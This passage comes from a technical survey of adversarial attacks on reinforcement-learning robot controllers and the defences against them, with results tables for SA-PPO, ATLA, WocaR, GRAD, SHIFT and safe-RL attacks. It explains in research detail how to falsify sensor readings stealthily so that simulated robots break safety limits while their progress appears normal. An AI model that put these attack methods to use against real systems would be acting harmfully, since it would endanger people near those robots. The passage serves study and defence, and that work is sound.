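If the noise in each joint is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, a false reading that shifts one joint's target by 0.02 radians (about one degree) adds ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 to the penalty. A shift of 0.2 radians adds 2, a hundred times as much, so the penalty mostly suppresses large jumps. By this estimate, D can be as large as 0.1 even for the one-degree shift. That puts the bound on lost reward at 1,980, but the robot can lose at most 100. Because the bound is too loose to guarantee anything here, only experiments can show whether the penalty protects a robot.

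Computing the penalty requires finding the most harmful false reading for every visited state. Plain gradient ascent can't start from the true reading, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. The team tried two alternatives: adding random noise to the search, and using the network's weights to compute an upper limit on its output. The second method can also provide certificates for single actions.

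### How well the penalty works

The experiments used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The team called its smoothed version SA-PPO and compared it with an older defence that falsifies the observations in half of all training steps. The table gives the average reward without an attack and then the lowest average across five attacks. The SA-PPO figures are for the version with random noise.

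| Simulated body | Ordinary PPO | Attacks in half the training steps | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

The older defence failed because its policies barely learned the task. SA-PPO helped on all three robots, though the hopper still lost 60% of its reward under attack. On the humanoid, which has 376 inputs, SA-PPO's penalty also raised the reward without an attack. The attack budgets were 0.075 for the hopper and humanoid and 0.05 for the walker, in rescaled units.

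Weak attacks can make a policy look robust when it isn't. The ordinary walker kept at least 4,469 points under three of the five attacks, including one that looks for the largest possible change in the action. But its score fell to 914 under the "robust Sarsa" attack, which first trains its own estimate of the policy's future reward and then looks for readings that lower that estimate. Evidently, a large change in the action does not always do much harm.

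### Finding the worst adversary by reinforcement learning

The same group went further in Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Once a policy is fixed, the policy and the physics together form a single environment in which the adversary acts. The adversary observes the true state, its action is the false reading ŝ, and it earns −r whenever the policy earns r. The probability of the next state is

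P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) × P(s′ | s, a)

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train the adversary. In practice the adversary outputs a change for each reading, and the software clips it to the budget.

The adversary doesn't need the policy's gradients, because it learns only from what happens after each false reading. Like Shi and colleagues' adversary for ANYmal, it only has to run the controller in a simulator.

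The learned adversary was stronger than every earlier attack in the comparison, which means the earlier results had overstated how robust these policies were. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, earned 5,687 points without an attack and 268 under the strongest earlier attack. Under the learned adversary it earned −872, because the false readings made it run in the wrong direction. Policies trained with the SA-PPO defence also earned less than they had under the strongest earlier attack on each robot, by 26% on Ant, 21% on the walker, 8% on HalfCheetah and 5% on the hopper.

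### A fragile network and a fragile plan

An attack can succeed for two reasons. The network may respond erratically to a tiny change in its input, which the smoothness penalty addresses. Or the plan may leave no room for error, as when a robot takes a shortcut along the edge of a pit.

The 2021 paper separates the two with a small grid world. An agent earns +1 for reaching a target and loses a point each time it enters a trap. Its policy is a lookup table, not a neural network. Without an attack, the agent walks straight to the target. An adversary that can shift the reported position by one cell up, down, left or right makes the agent walk into a trap repeatedly and never reach the target. Smoothing a network would not help here, because the plan fails whenever the position is wrong by one cell.

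The team countered the attack by giving the agent memory. When the adversary follows a fixed rule, the defender faces a partially observable problem, in which the true state is hidden but the readings still contain information about it. A single false position is consistent with several true cells, but the previous reading and the agent's last move rule some of them out. The team used an approximate planning method to find a policy for this grid with only eight memory states, and it reached the target almost as reliably as if nobody had interfered. But that policy was designed against one known adversary, and a new adversary trained against it might be more effective than the original.

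Planning of this kind doesn't scale to robots, so the team gave the policy a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and trained it with a method called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). Like RARL, ATLA trains the policy and the adversary in turn, keeping one fixed while the other improves, but ATLA's adversary falsifies sensor readings instead of applying forces. Each figure below is the lowest average reward across six kinds of attack, including attacks by newly trained adversaries. For each method, the team trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

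| Simulated body | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA without memory | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

Without memory, ATLA did worse than SA-PPO on every robot. Adding memory improved ATLA on all of them, but memory without adversarial training did not protect the policy. An ordinary PPO policy with a recurrent network scored −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. This fits the results for ANYmal, which lost its balance even though its field-tested controller had memory.

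The combination in the last column did best on all four bodies, which supports the idea that the network and the plan need separate fixes. The gain is largest on Ant, where ATLA with memory earned only 716 on its own. Without an attack, the combined method earned 6% to 14% less than ordinary PPO on three of the bodies and slightly more on the hopper. Increasing the smoothness penalty alone did not match ATLA's robustness at any setting, and the highest setting tried on the hopper reduced the reward without an attack to 1,436.

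### Estimating the worst case without training an attacker

ATLA roughly doubles the number of simulated steps because the adversary must be trained too. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), which estimates the worst outcome of an attack without carrying one out.

For each state, the method first works out which actions an attacker could cause. It passes the whole range of permitted readings through the network layer by layer and obtains an upper and a lower limit for every output. Call the resulting set of actions A(s). A second network Q then learns the worst future reward from recorded experience, using the target

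Q(s, a) = r + γ × minimum over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

The training target uses the value of the worst next action an attacker could cause, rather than the value of the action the policy intends to take, which ordinary training would use.

Suppose a robot can take a narrow ledge or a wide path. On the ledge, its intended next action is worth 10 points, but a false sensor reading could cause an action worth −50. On the path, the intended action is worth 8, and the worst action an attacker could cause is worth 7. Ordinary training teaches the robot to take the ledge, while training on the worst-case values teaches it to take the path. A smoothness penalty might make the bad action on the ledge less likely, but it doesn't teach the robot to avoid the ledge.

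WocaR also applies the smoothness penalty more heavily in states where a mistake is costly. Its measure of importance is the difference between the best and worst action:

importance(s) = maximum over a of Q(s, a) − minimum over a of Q(s, a)

Here Q is the ordinary estimate without an attack. In the video game Pong, importance is high when the ball is close to the paddle and low when it is far away.

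On the simulated walker, WocaR's reward under the strongest attack was 20% higher than that of PA-ATLA, an improved version of ATLA, with about half the training steps and time. PA-ATLA's walker hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker. WocaR's walker lowered its body, which makes it harder to topple whatever the cause, so this gait is more likely to help against attacks that were not part of the training.

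In Atari games, a policy's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. In BankHeist, a smoothed policy (the version of SA-PPO for games) earned 1,245 points without an attack and 1,176 under a standard gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 3/255. It earned 489 under PA-AD, a learned attack that first chooses how to distort the policy's action probabilities and then computes an image that produces that distortion. PA-AD reduced the smoothed policy's reward by 61% and WocaR's by 38%, from 1,220 to 754.

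The action limits are wide, so A(s) includes some actions that no attack could cause, which makes the worst-case estimate pessimistic. The estimate is still not a proof, because Q is a trained network and its values can be too high or too low.

### Errors that change slowly

The adversaries above may add a large error to the left to the sensor reading at one step and a large error to the right at the next. Such jumps are often less harmful than a steady error. In the toy tilt model from the first section, a disturbance that alternates between +1 and −1 degree leaves a tilt error of about half a degree, compared with ten degrees for a constant disturbance of the same size.

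Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, define a temporally coupled attack by two limits on the error pₜ = ŝₜ − sₜ:

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε

‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

The first limit, ε, is the usual one on the size of the error, and the second, ε̄, limits how much the error can change from one step to the next. In most of the experiments, ε̄ is a fifth of ε, so an error needs at least ten steps to go from one extreme to the other. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, the second limit has no effect. The attack on ANYmal's orientation estimate also fits this definition.

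Coupled attacks sometimes did more damage than standard ones, even though the extra limit cannot make the worst possible attack stronger, because every coupled attack is also permitted without it. In one simulated task, a robot trained with WocaR kept its balance under the standard attack but tended to fall to one side under the coupled one. The coupled attack on a WocaR policy worked well with ε̄ = 0.02 and became less effective as Liang and colleagues relaxed the limit. They suggest that a good attack is easier to find when there are fewer errors to choose from. If so, the adversaries without the limit had not found the worst attack, and the robustness measured with them was too high.

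Their defence, GRAD, keeps a collection of past policies for each side instead of only the latest. It repeats four steps:

1. Play every stored controller against every stored adversary and record the rewards.
2. Compute a mixture for each side such that neither can gain by changing its own mixture.
3. Train a new controller against the adversaries' mixture and a new adversary against the controllers' mixture.
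4. Add both to the collections.

Old adversaries stay in the collection, so a controller that forgets how to handle one loses reward. This addresses a problem that appeared in the ANYmal experiments, where repairing a weakness on one side left a weakness on the other. Liang and colleagues proved that the training process reaches an approximate equilibrium when runs have a fixed length and the number of possible actions is finite. The proof doesn't cover the robots in their experiments, because joint targets are continuous.

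Under coupled observation attacks, GRAD scored 45% higher than the strongest earlier defence, averaged over five simulated bodies. When the limit on change applied instead to the average error of the last ten steps, GRAD still led, though its lead ranged from 5% on HalfCheetah (4,439 points against WocaR's 4,228) to 36% on the humanoid (2,736 against 2,017). GRAD also kept its advantage under attacks on actions, where its lead on the humanoid was 40% under coupled attacks and 17% under standard ones.

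Some of this lead may come from longer training. GRAD was trained for 10 to 20 million steps, and the ATLA baselines for 2 to 10 million. GRAD was also trained against coupled attacks, whereas WocaR was not. The fairest comparison is with a version of PA-ATLA that was trained against a coupled adversary, and GRAD outperformed that version too.

### Attacks on the readings that matter most

An attacker can also concentrate on particular sensors. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this with a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to avoid hazards on its way to a goal. When the attack was spread evenly over all its readings, the robot made small detours but still reached the goal. When the same attack budget was concentrated on the readings from straight ahead, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

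The paper's attack, STAR, automates the choice. It starts from the fast gradient sign method and gives each reading i a weight:

change to reading i = ε × weightᵢ × sign( ∂J / ∂xᵢ )

A small network, trained by reinforcement learning to lower the robot's long-term reward, sorts the readings into critical and unimportant ones. Critical readings receive the weight β and the others 1 − β, so with β = 0.8 the attack can change a critical reading by up to 0.8ε and an unimportant one by up to 0.2ε. STAR also has a term that drives the robot into more varied states, where its policy has probably had less training. Zhang, Duan and colleagues, whose attack on a running ANYmal appeared earlier, use the same weights but adjust β during training, so that the attack tests changes to many readings at first and focuses on fewer later.

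No weight exceeds 1, so when each reading has its own limit, concentrating the attack on the critical sensors does not allow larger changes to their readings. It only removes changes that would have had little effect. This makes the attack harder to notice and means the attacker needs to control fewer sensors.

On Aliengo, a simulated four-legged robot running at 3.8 metres a second, random noise with ε = 0.025 lowered the reward per step by 1.5%. The fast gradient sign method lowered it by 13%. A variant with 20 smaller steps lowered it by 28% and raised the rate of falls from 0.46 to 1.23 per hundred control steps. The paper reports that STAR outperformed these attacks. The attacked policies were ordinary PPO policies without any of the defences above, so the results add to the evidence that undefended walkers are vulnerable but don't show how well SA-PPO, ATLA, WocaR or GRAD would resist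 these attacks.

### Generated camera images

For robots that steer by camera, a more basic problem is that a per-pixel budget doesn't cover attacks that remove a pedestrian from the image. Changing every pixel by up to 15/255 adds visible noise but leaves the pedestrian in place. Removing the pedestrian may affect only a small part of the image, but it changes those pixels by far more than any such budget allows.

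Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, attack policies with images of this second kind. They use a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They train it on normal recordings to generate the next camera frame from the previous ones. During an attack, each step includes one correction that steers the policy towards actions with a low expected reward in the true state and another that keeps the image realistic.

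The attack, called SHIFT, has two versions. SHIFT-O works from the true previous frames and changes a detail, such as a pedestrian on a crossing. SHIFT-I works from its own earlier false frames, so it can build a false sequence in which, for example, the car has already passed the crossing when the real car has not.

The next table gives average rewards in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, and in the driving simulator AirSim. Without a defence or an attack, the policy averaged 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in AirSim. The defences DP-DQN and DMBP themselves use diffusion models to clean up false images before the policy acts on them.

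| Defence | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN (smoothness penalty) | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In AirSim, the car did no better with the smoothness penalty or worst-case-aware training than with no defence. The diffusion defences kept about half of the reward under SHIFT-O but almost none under SHIFT-I. In Pong, WocaR scored 19.7 out of 21 against small pixel changes, but it lost every point under SHIFT, for a score of −21. Sun and colleagues report the reward without an attack only for the undefended policy, so some of the gap in the table may come from defended policies that play or drive less well even when not attacked.

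Older attacks hardly affected the diffusion defences. In Freeway, DP-DQN still earned a reward of 29.0 under PA-AD with a budget of 15/255, and 28.5 under the temporally coupled version, whose perturbations change slowly. SHIFT-I, which changes the content of the image, reduced the reward to 10.6.

SHIFT also works when it steers the policy at only a quarter of the time steps, chosen with WocaR's measure of importance. Under this limit, SHIFT-I left the five defended cars with between 3.9 and 10.5 points. The attack still falsifies the camera feed at every time step, because the false images have to show a continuous drive between the steps at which it steers the policy.

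The attacker needs the true camera image in real time, the policy, knowledge of its defences, and a diffusion model trained for that environment. A single genuine frame would expose SHIFT-I, and a second sensor such as radar might reveal the missing pedestrian. But even if a camera policy withstands every change of up to 15/255 per pixel, its robustness to attacks like these is unknown, because they can change pixels by more than that. The rewards in the table also don't show how dangerous the failures were, because a car can lose points by hitting a pedestrian or by waiting at an empty crossing.

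## Attacks that break safety limits while the task goes well

A robot under attack may lose reward because it has become dangerous or only because it has become slow. Safe reinforcement learning distinguishes the two by measuring safety cost separately from reward. Liu and colleagues falsified the observations of policies trained this way and made a simulated car break its safety rules at about 90% of time steps while earning more reward than it did without an attack.

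### Tempting policies

In most tasks that need a safety limit, some dangerous behaviour earns more reward than any safe behaviour. A car rewarded for distance, for example, can go farther by speeding. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it has a higher expected reward than the best policy within the safety limit.

Tempting policies earn more reward than the best policy that stays within the safety limit, so all of them must break the limit.

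Some tasks have no tempting policies because their most rewarding behaviour is also safe, so ordinary training will find a safe policy. A task also has none if its safety limit is so loose that no policy can break it.

### Why the best safe policy has no slack

Suppose the limit is an expected cost of 5 per run. Policy A earns 500 points at a cost of 2, and a tempting policy B earns 620 points at a cost of 182. Now let the robot choose at random before each run, so that it follows B in one run out of 60 and A in the rest:

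expected cost = 59/60 × 2 + 1/60 × 182 = 5

expected reward = 59/60 × 500 + 1/60 × 620 = 502

The mixture respects the limit and gets more reward than A, so A was not the best safe policy. The same mixing improves any policy whose expected cost is below the limit, so the best safe policy has an expected cost of exactly 5. Most robots don't need the random choice, because they can raise their expected cost to the limit gradually, for instance by driving a little faster.

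This policy's expected cost is already at the limit of 5, so an attacker who raises it by any amount pushes it over. If even a tiny false reading can do that, the policy has no safety margin under attack. Expected cost is an average over many runs, so the cost of a single run can be above or below 5 even without an attacker.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal. Liu and colleagues set the cost limit at 5, but their car's average cost without an attack was only 0.16. The unused allowance gave little protection, because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the speed limit. A car that always drives at 99% of the speed limit has no safety cost but almost no room for error. The tested car probably drove close to the speed limit, since random sensor errors alone raised its cost to 16.7.

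### The two attacks

Liu and colleagues designed one attack to raise the safety cost and another to raise the reward. Each picks a false reading ŝ from the set B(s) of readings within the budget:

maximum-cost attack: choose ŝ in B(s) to maximise E( Q_c(s, a) )

maximum-reward attack: choose ŝ in B(s) to maximise E( Q_r(s, a) )

In both formulas, the policy draws its action a from π(a | ŝ), so it responds to the false reading ŝ, while the true state s determines what happens next. Q_c and Q_r are trained networks that estimate the future safety cost and reward after an action. The attacker starts from the true reading, computes a small change that would raise the estimate, and applies it, repeating this up to 200 times while staying within the budget. The search usually takes less than 10 milliseconds. These are white-box attacks because they require the policy's weights and both estimates.

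An attacker can make a robot unsafe by raising its reward. A robot that acts on false readings behaves as if it had a different policy. If the original policy earned the most reward of any safe policy, then any policy that earns more, called a tempting policy, must break the safety limit. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the safety rule to cause a violation.

This argument holds only if the original policy is the best possible one. An attack can raise the reward of a slower, more cautious policy without making it unsafe.

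### Results on six simulated tasks

The experiments used a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant", each with two tasks. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for progress along a corridor and incurs a cost when it leaves the corridor or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a large circle that lies partly outside the permitted area.

Liu and colleagues trained five copies of each policy from different random seeds and tested each copy in 50 runs per attack. The attacker could change each number in the observation by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. The table gives averages for policies trained without attacks.

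| Task (steps per run) | Reward, no attack | Reward, maximum-reward attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, maximum-cost attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run (200) | 561 | 625 | 0.16 | 184 | 184 |
| Drone-Run (100) | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 | 79 |
| Ant-Run (200) | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 66 | 121 |
| Car-Circle (300) | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 39 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle (300) | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 24 | 20 |
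| Ant-Circle (300) | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 67 | 81 |

The maximum-reward attack did clearly more damage than the maximum-cost attack on three tasks and about the same on the others. Liu and colleagues think the outcome depends heavily on how accurate the reward and cost estimates are. A well-trained policy rarely incurs a safety cost, so the cost network has few examples of unsafe behavior to learn from, whereas nearly every step provides information about reward.

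The attack didn't always raise the reward, and it lowered it by a third on Car-Circle and by 83% on Drone-Circle. The reward estimate assumes that the policy will receive true readings from the next step on, but the attacker falsifies those too, so the total reward can fall.

The cost of 184 on Car-Run measures how often the car broke a rule, but not how badly. Reward in this task mainly measures progress, so the attacked car was probably only about 11% faster on average. Another car, trained with random sensor noise, earned just 5% more reward under the maximum-cost attack and still had a cost of 184.

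### Why lowering the reward can keep a robot safe

An attacker who tries to minimise the reward makes the car drive slowly, which takes it further below the speed limit. On Car-Run, this attack cut the reward to 497 and the safety cost to zero. On Ant-Run, it cut the reward by 180 points and left the cost at 0.03. As in the ANYmal experiments, testing with only this attack would have missed the danger.

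Attacks that change the robot's action as much as possible only sometimes make it less safe. On Car-Run, such an attack lowered the reward to 501 and the cost to 0.04. In Liu and colleagues' videos of Car-Circle, the car drives badly under this attack but stays inside the boundary. On Drone-Run, however, the same attack caused a cost of 48. A large change in the action can push a robot either towards danger or away from it.

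Liu and colleagues also tried attacking only in the riskiest tenth of states, judged by estimated future cost. With the action-changing attack, this raised the cost from 5 to 22 on Car-Circle but lowered it from 48 to 2 on Drone-Run.

### How easy the attack is to notice

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes the maximum-reward attack as "particularly stealthy". Operators can easily monitor progress and usually set an alarm for poor performance, but few would investigate a delivery vehicle that arrives early. Safety signals may not indicate a problem until there is a collision.

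The attack is much easier to detect if the operator also sets an upper limit on the reward. Without an attack, the Car-Run reward had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, so a rise of 64 points would be obvious. On a real road, travel times vary far more, and a trip that is 11% faster might not stand out. An independent speed sensor would still reveal the speeding, unless the attacker could falsify it too.

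### Adversarial training with a safety limit

As a defence, Liu and colleagues trained policies on runs in which an attacker falsified every observation. The learning algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, combines reward and safety cost:

maximise E( reward under attack ) − λ × ( E( cost under attack ) − 5 )

The weight λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The attack budget starts small and grows steadily so that the policy can still learn the task.

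The next table compares ordinary safe training with training against the maximum-reward attack. "Highest cost" is the highest average cost under any of five attacks: the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, the two versions of the action-changing attack, and random noise.

| Task | Ordinary: reward without attack | Ordinary: highest cost | Adversarial: reward without attack | Adversarial: highest cost |
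|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 184 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 79 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 121 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 89 | 275 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 42 | 358 | 12.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 81 | 123 | 5.7 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the cost on every task, but three of the six policies still exceeded the limit of 5 under at least one attack. They also lost 11% to 49% of their reward. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* later tested a different attack on these policies and found that adversarial training protected them inconsistently (see the next section).

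In Drone-Run, policies that stayed within the cost limit under the maximum-cost attack had much higher costs under the maximum-reward attack. A drone trained against the maximum-cost attack had a cost of 3.0 under that attack and 13.5 under the maximum-reward attack, and its reward without an attack fell by 24% to 263. A drone trained with random noise had a cost of 0.04 under the maximum-cost attack and 33 under the maximum-reward attack. In theory, a policy that stays within the limit under the maximum-cost attack is safe against every attack of the same budget, because no other attack can cause a higher cost. But this guarantee requires a perfect maximum-cost attack, and an attack that relies on a trained cost estimate can miss the worst reading.

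### Slack and smoothness

The adversarially trained cars were still easy to influence. The maximum-reward attack raised the reward of the car in the table by 11%, from 498 to 552, the same percentage as for the undefended car. The defended car stayed safe because it started at a lower speed. Even under attack, its reward was lower than the undefended car's reward without an attack.

Results from other training algorithms fit this explanation. Two undefended cars, trained with FOCOPS and CVPO, earned 509 and 530 points without an attack, and the maximum-cost attack raised their costs to only 27 and 23. A car trained with SAC-Lagrangian earned 545 points and had a cost of 168 under the same attack. The cars may differ in other ways, but those that drove further below the speed limit were generally safer.

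The smoothness penalty from the previous section instead makes a car's actions less sensitive to false readings. Liu and colleagues combined this penalty with the maximum-cost attack. On Car-Run, the resulting car earned 552 points without an attack and 568 under it. Its cost under attack was 3.3, which is within the limit, and it gave up less speed than the adversarially trained cars.

This combination did not work reliably on other tasks. On Drone-Run, using the penalty with the maximum-reward attack left the drone with a reward of 0.3, which means it hardly moved. The penalty makes the policy's action for a false reading match its action for the true one. The maximum-reward attack chooses false readings that trigger highly rewarding actions, so the penalty trains the policy to give up those actions.

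### The bound on safety cost

Liu and colleagues also proved a bound that contains both smoothness and closeness to danger. Let L measure how abruptly the policy reacts, so that a false reading within the budget ε can shift its action probabilities by at most Lε. Let p be the highest probability, over all possible actions, that the robot's next step is unsafe. If each step costs at most 1, a single false reading raises the expected future cost by at most

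2Lε × ( p + γ / (1 − γ) )

A smoother policy has a smaller L, a weaker attacker has a smaller ε, and a robot further from danger has a smaller p. If the policy ignores its sensors, L is zero and false readings have no effect, as with the coin toss in the previous section.

For an attack on every step, the bound is

cost under attack ≤ d + 2Lε × ( 1 / (1 − γ) + 4γLε / (1 − γ)² ) × ( p_max + γ / (1 − γ) )

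where d is the safety limit and p_max is the largest value of p in any state. The earlier calculation for this bound showed that it is too loose for practical use unless an attack can barely change the policy's actions.

The bound also falls very little when the robot stays away from danger. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, γ / (1 − γ) is 199, so reducing p from 1 to 0 lowers the single-reading bound by only half a percent. This is because the proof assumes the robot could incur the full cost at every step after the false reading. If an engineer knew that the expected future cost never exceeded 5, the bracket would shrink to about p + 5, and the same change in p would lower the bound by about 17%. The Car-Run results are better evidence than the bound for the value of staying away from danger.

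### Attacks guided by written safety rules

The maximum-cost attack depends on a learned estimate of danger. In 2024, Jiang, Liu and Kong, in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, used the robot's written safety rules instead. They attacked policies whose tasks were defined in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that involve time. A navigation task might read:

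eventually( distance to goal < goal radius ) and always( distance to hazard > hazard radius )

The logic also gives each requirement a score, which is positive if the robot meets the requirement and negative if not. The "always" score is the robot's closest approach to the hazard, similar to the measure defined earlier. The "eventually" score is the robot's best progress towards the goal so far. The score for the whole task is the lower of the two.

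Jiang and colleagues used this scoring rule to show why a reward-lowering attack can fail to make a robot less safe. Suppose the robot has come no closer than 3 m to the goal region and 0.5 m to the hazard. Its score is the lower of −3 and 0.5, which is −3. An attacker can keep the score low by keeping the robot away from the goal. Steering it 0.1 m into the hazard would change the safety score to −0.1, but the total would still be −3, so the attacker would gain nothing. The argument depends on this scoring rule, because a reward with a large penalty for each collision would give the attacker a reason to cause one.

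Their own attack reverses the safety rule, so the attacker's goal becomes "eventually enter the hazard". It has two steps:

1. Find a harmful action. An attacker who knows the physics computes the action that most lowers the safety score at the next step. Otherwise the attacker trains a second policy on the reversed rule and uses its action.
2. Find a false reading within the budget that brings the robot's action as close as possible to the harmful one. An attacker without access to the robot's policy trains a substitute for this step.

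The team tested the attack on two navigation tasks and on simple models of a motor and a bicycle, with 500 runs for each setting. The table gives the share of runs with a safety violation at a budget of 0.15. Without an attack, the share was below 2% on every task.

| What the attacker knows | PointGoal | CarCircle | Motor | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and physics | 74.6% | 90.4% | 46.0% | 46.2% |
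| Policy only | 62.4% | 32.6% | 41.2% | 38.6% |
| Physics only | 52.0% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 35.6% |
| Neither | 38.6% | 19.2% | 22.4% | 28.8% |
| Neither, best of three older attacks | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 23.0% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison. The new attack was much stronger on PointGoal, but its leads on CarCircle and the motor are small enough to be due to chance. The attacker in the "neither" row still knows the written safety rules and can alter every sensor. But the attack plans only one step ahead, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that planning a sequence of harmful actions could make it stronger.

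Unlike the successful maximum-reward attacks, this attack made the robot fail at its task. When the attacker had full knowledge, the attack cut the share of CarCircle runs that reached their goal from over 95% to 4.8%. Jiang and colleagues call it stealthy because the false readings must show at least as much progress as the true ones. An operator who relied on the robot's sensors would therefore think the task was going well.

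### Training against attacks that build up over time

An attacker can also increase a sensor error gradually, for example by moving a warehouse robot's reported position a little further to one side at each step. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, combined safe reinforcement learning with a defence against such attacks. They started from the temporally coupled attacks that Liang and colleagues had introduced, which limit how much an error pₜ can change between steps, and let this limit grow:

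‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε̄ₜ, where ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖

Larger errors allow faster changes later, while the error itself must stay within the usual budget ε. Suppose that ε is 0.05, α is 0.1, and the initial error and the initial limit on its change per step are both 0.01. The error can then reach 0.05 in three steps. If the attacker keeps it there, the limit rises to 0.1 after about 20 steps. The attacker can then switch the error from -0.05 to 0.05 in a single step, so the limit no longer restricts the attack.

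The main part of the defence is a network that estimates the worst safety cost an attacker could cause. It applies the idea behind WocaR, the worst-case-aware method from the previous section, to cost instead of reward, so it learns from the highest-cost next action that a false reading could trigger. Training then keeps both this worst-case cost and the ordinary expected cost below the safety limit. The paper's definition takes the maximum cost over the possible next actions, but its training formula takes the minimum, which would estimate the cost of the safest action instead. This is probably a mistake, since the minimum is correct for reward.

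TCRL also limits how well recent rewards predict later ones and how quickly the spread of recent rewards can change. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker could otherwise learn the pattern of rewards and exploit it. However, the attack in their tests used estimates of future reward and cost and didn't need to predict rewards from past ones.

The experiments used a simulated ball and car on the Run and Circle tasks, with ten random seeds and 50 runs per setting. The gradual attack is designed to lower the reward and raise the cost at the same time. The table compares TCRL with Liu and colleagues' training against the maximum-cost attack.

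| Task | Maximum-cost attack: Liu and colleagues | Maximum-cost attack: TCRL | Gradual attack: Liu and colleagues | Gradual attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 | 15.6 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 6.6 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under the gradual attack on all four tasks, by a wide margin on the two ball tasks. Xu and colleagues report that it reduces the cost by up to 190.77 times, but that figure compares it with a car trained on random noise, whose cost was 34.5. Liu and colleagues' method already kept the cost below 1 on the same task, and TCRL halved it.

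Xu and colleagues removed parts of the defence one at a time to find out which ones matter. Without the worst-case cost network, the cost under the gradual attack rose to 17.5 on Ball-Circle, 27.6 on Ball-Run, 4.8 on Car-Circle and 20.5 on Car-Run. Removing the reward rules instead lowered the reward on every task but had little effect on safety, and the cost fell to zero on Ball-Circle and Car-Run.

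In Car-Run, the TCRL car earned 760 points without an attack and 900 under the gradual attack, which is hard to explain because that attack tries to lower the reward. An undefended car earned 882 points under the maximum-cost attack, with a cost of 282. If reward mainly measures progress, as in Liu and colleagues' version of the task, the TCRL car went further than the speeding undefended car while almost never breaking the speed limit. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to a cautious strategy that works better under attack, but that doesn't explain how the car could go so far without speeding.

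A real attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so a defence should be judged by its worst result. Across all the attacks Xu and colleagues tried, TCRL's highest cost was lower than that of Liu and colleagues' method on the two ball tasks but higher on the two car tasks.

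## Attacking an unknown controller using only recordings of safe behaviour

The attacks on safety limits in the previous section depend on information that an operator can keep secret. Liu and colleagues used the policy's weights and its estimates of future reward and cost, and Jiang and colleagues gave even their least informed attacker the written safety rules. Recordings of a robot at work are more likely to be public, because researchers release them to help others train safe controllers. Fan, Jiang, Liu and Kong needed only 20 such recordings to attack a controller in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026).

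### What different attackers need

Without the policy's weights, an attacker can't calculate how a false reading will change the robot's action. One alternative is to experiment on the controller, as the adversary that toppled ANYmal did in simulation.

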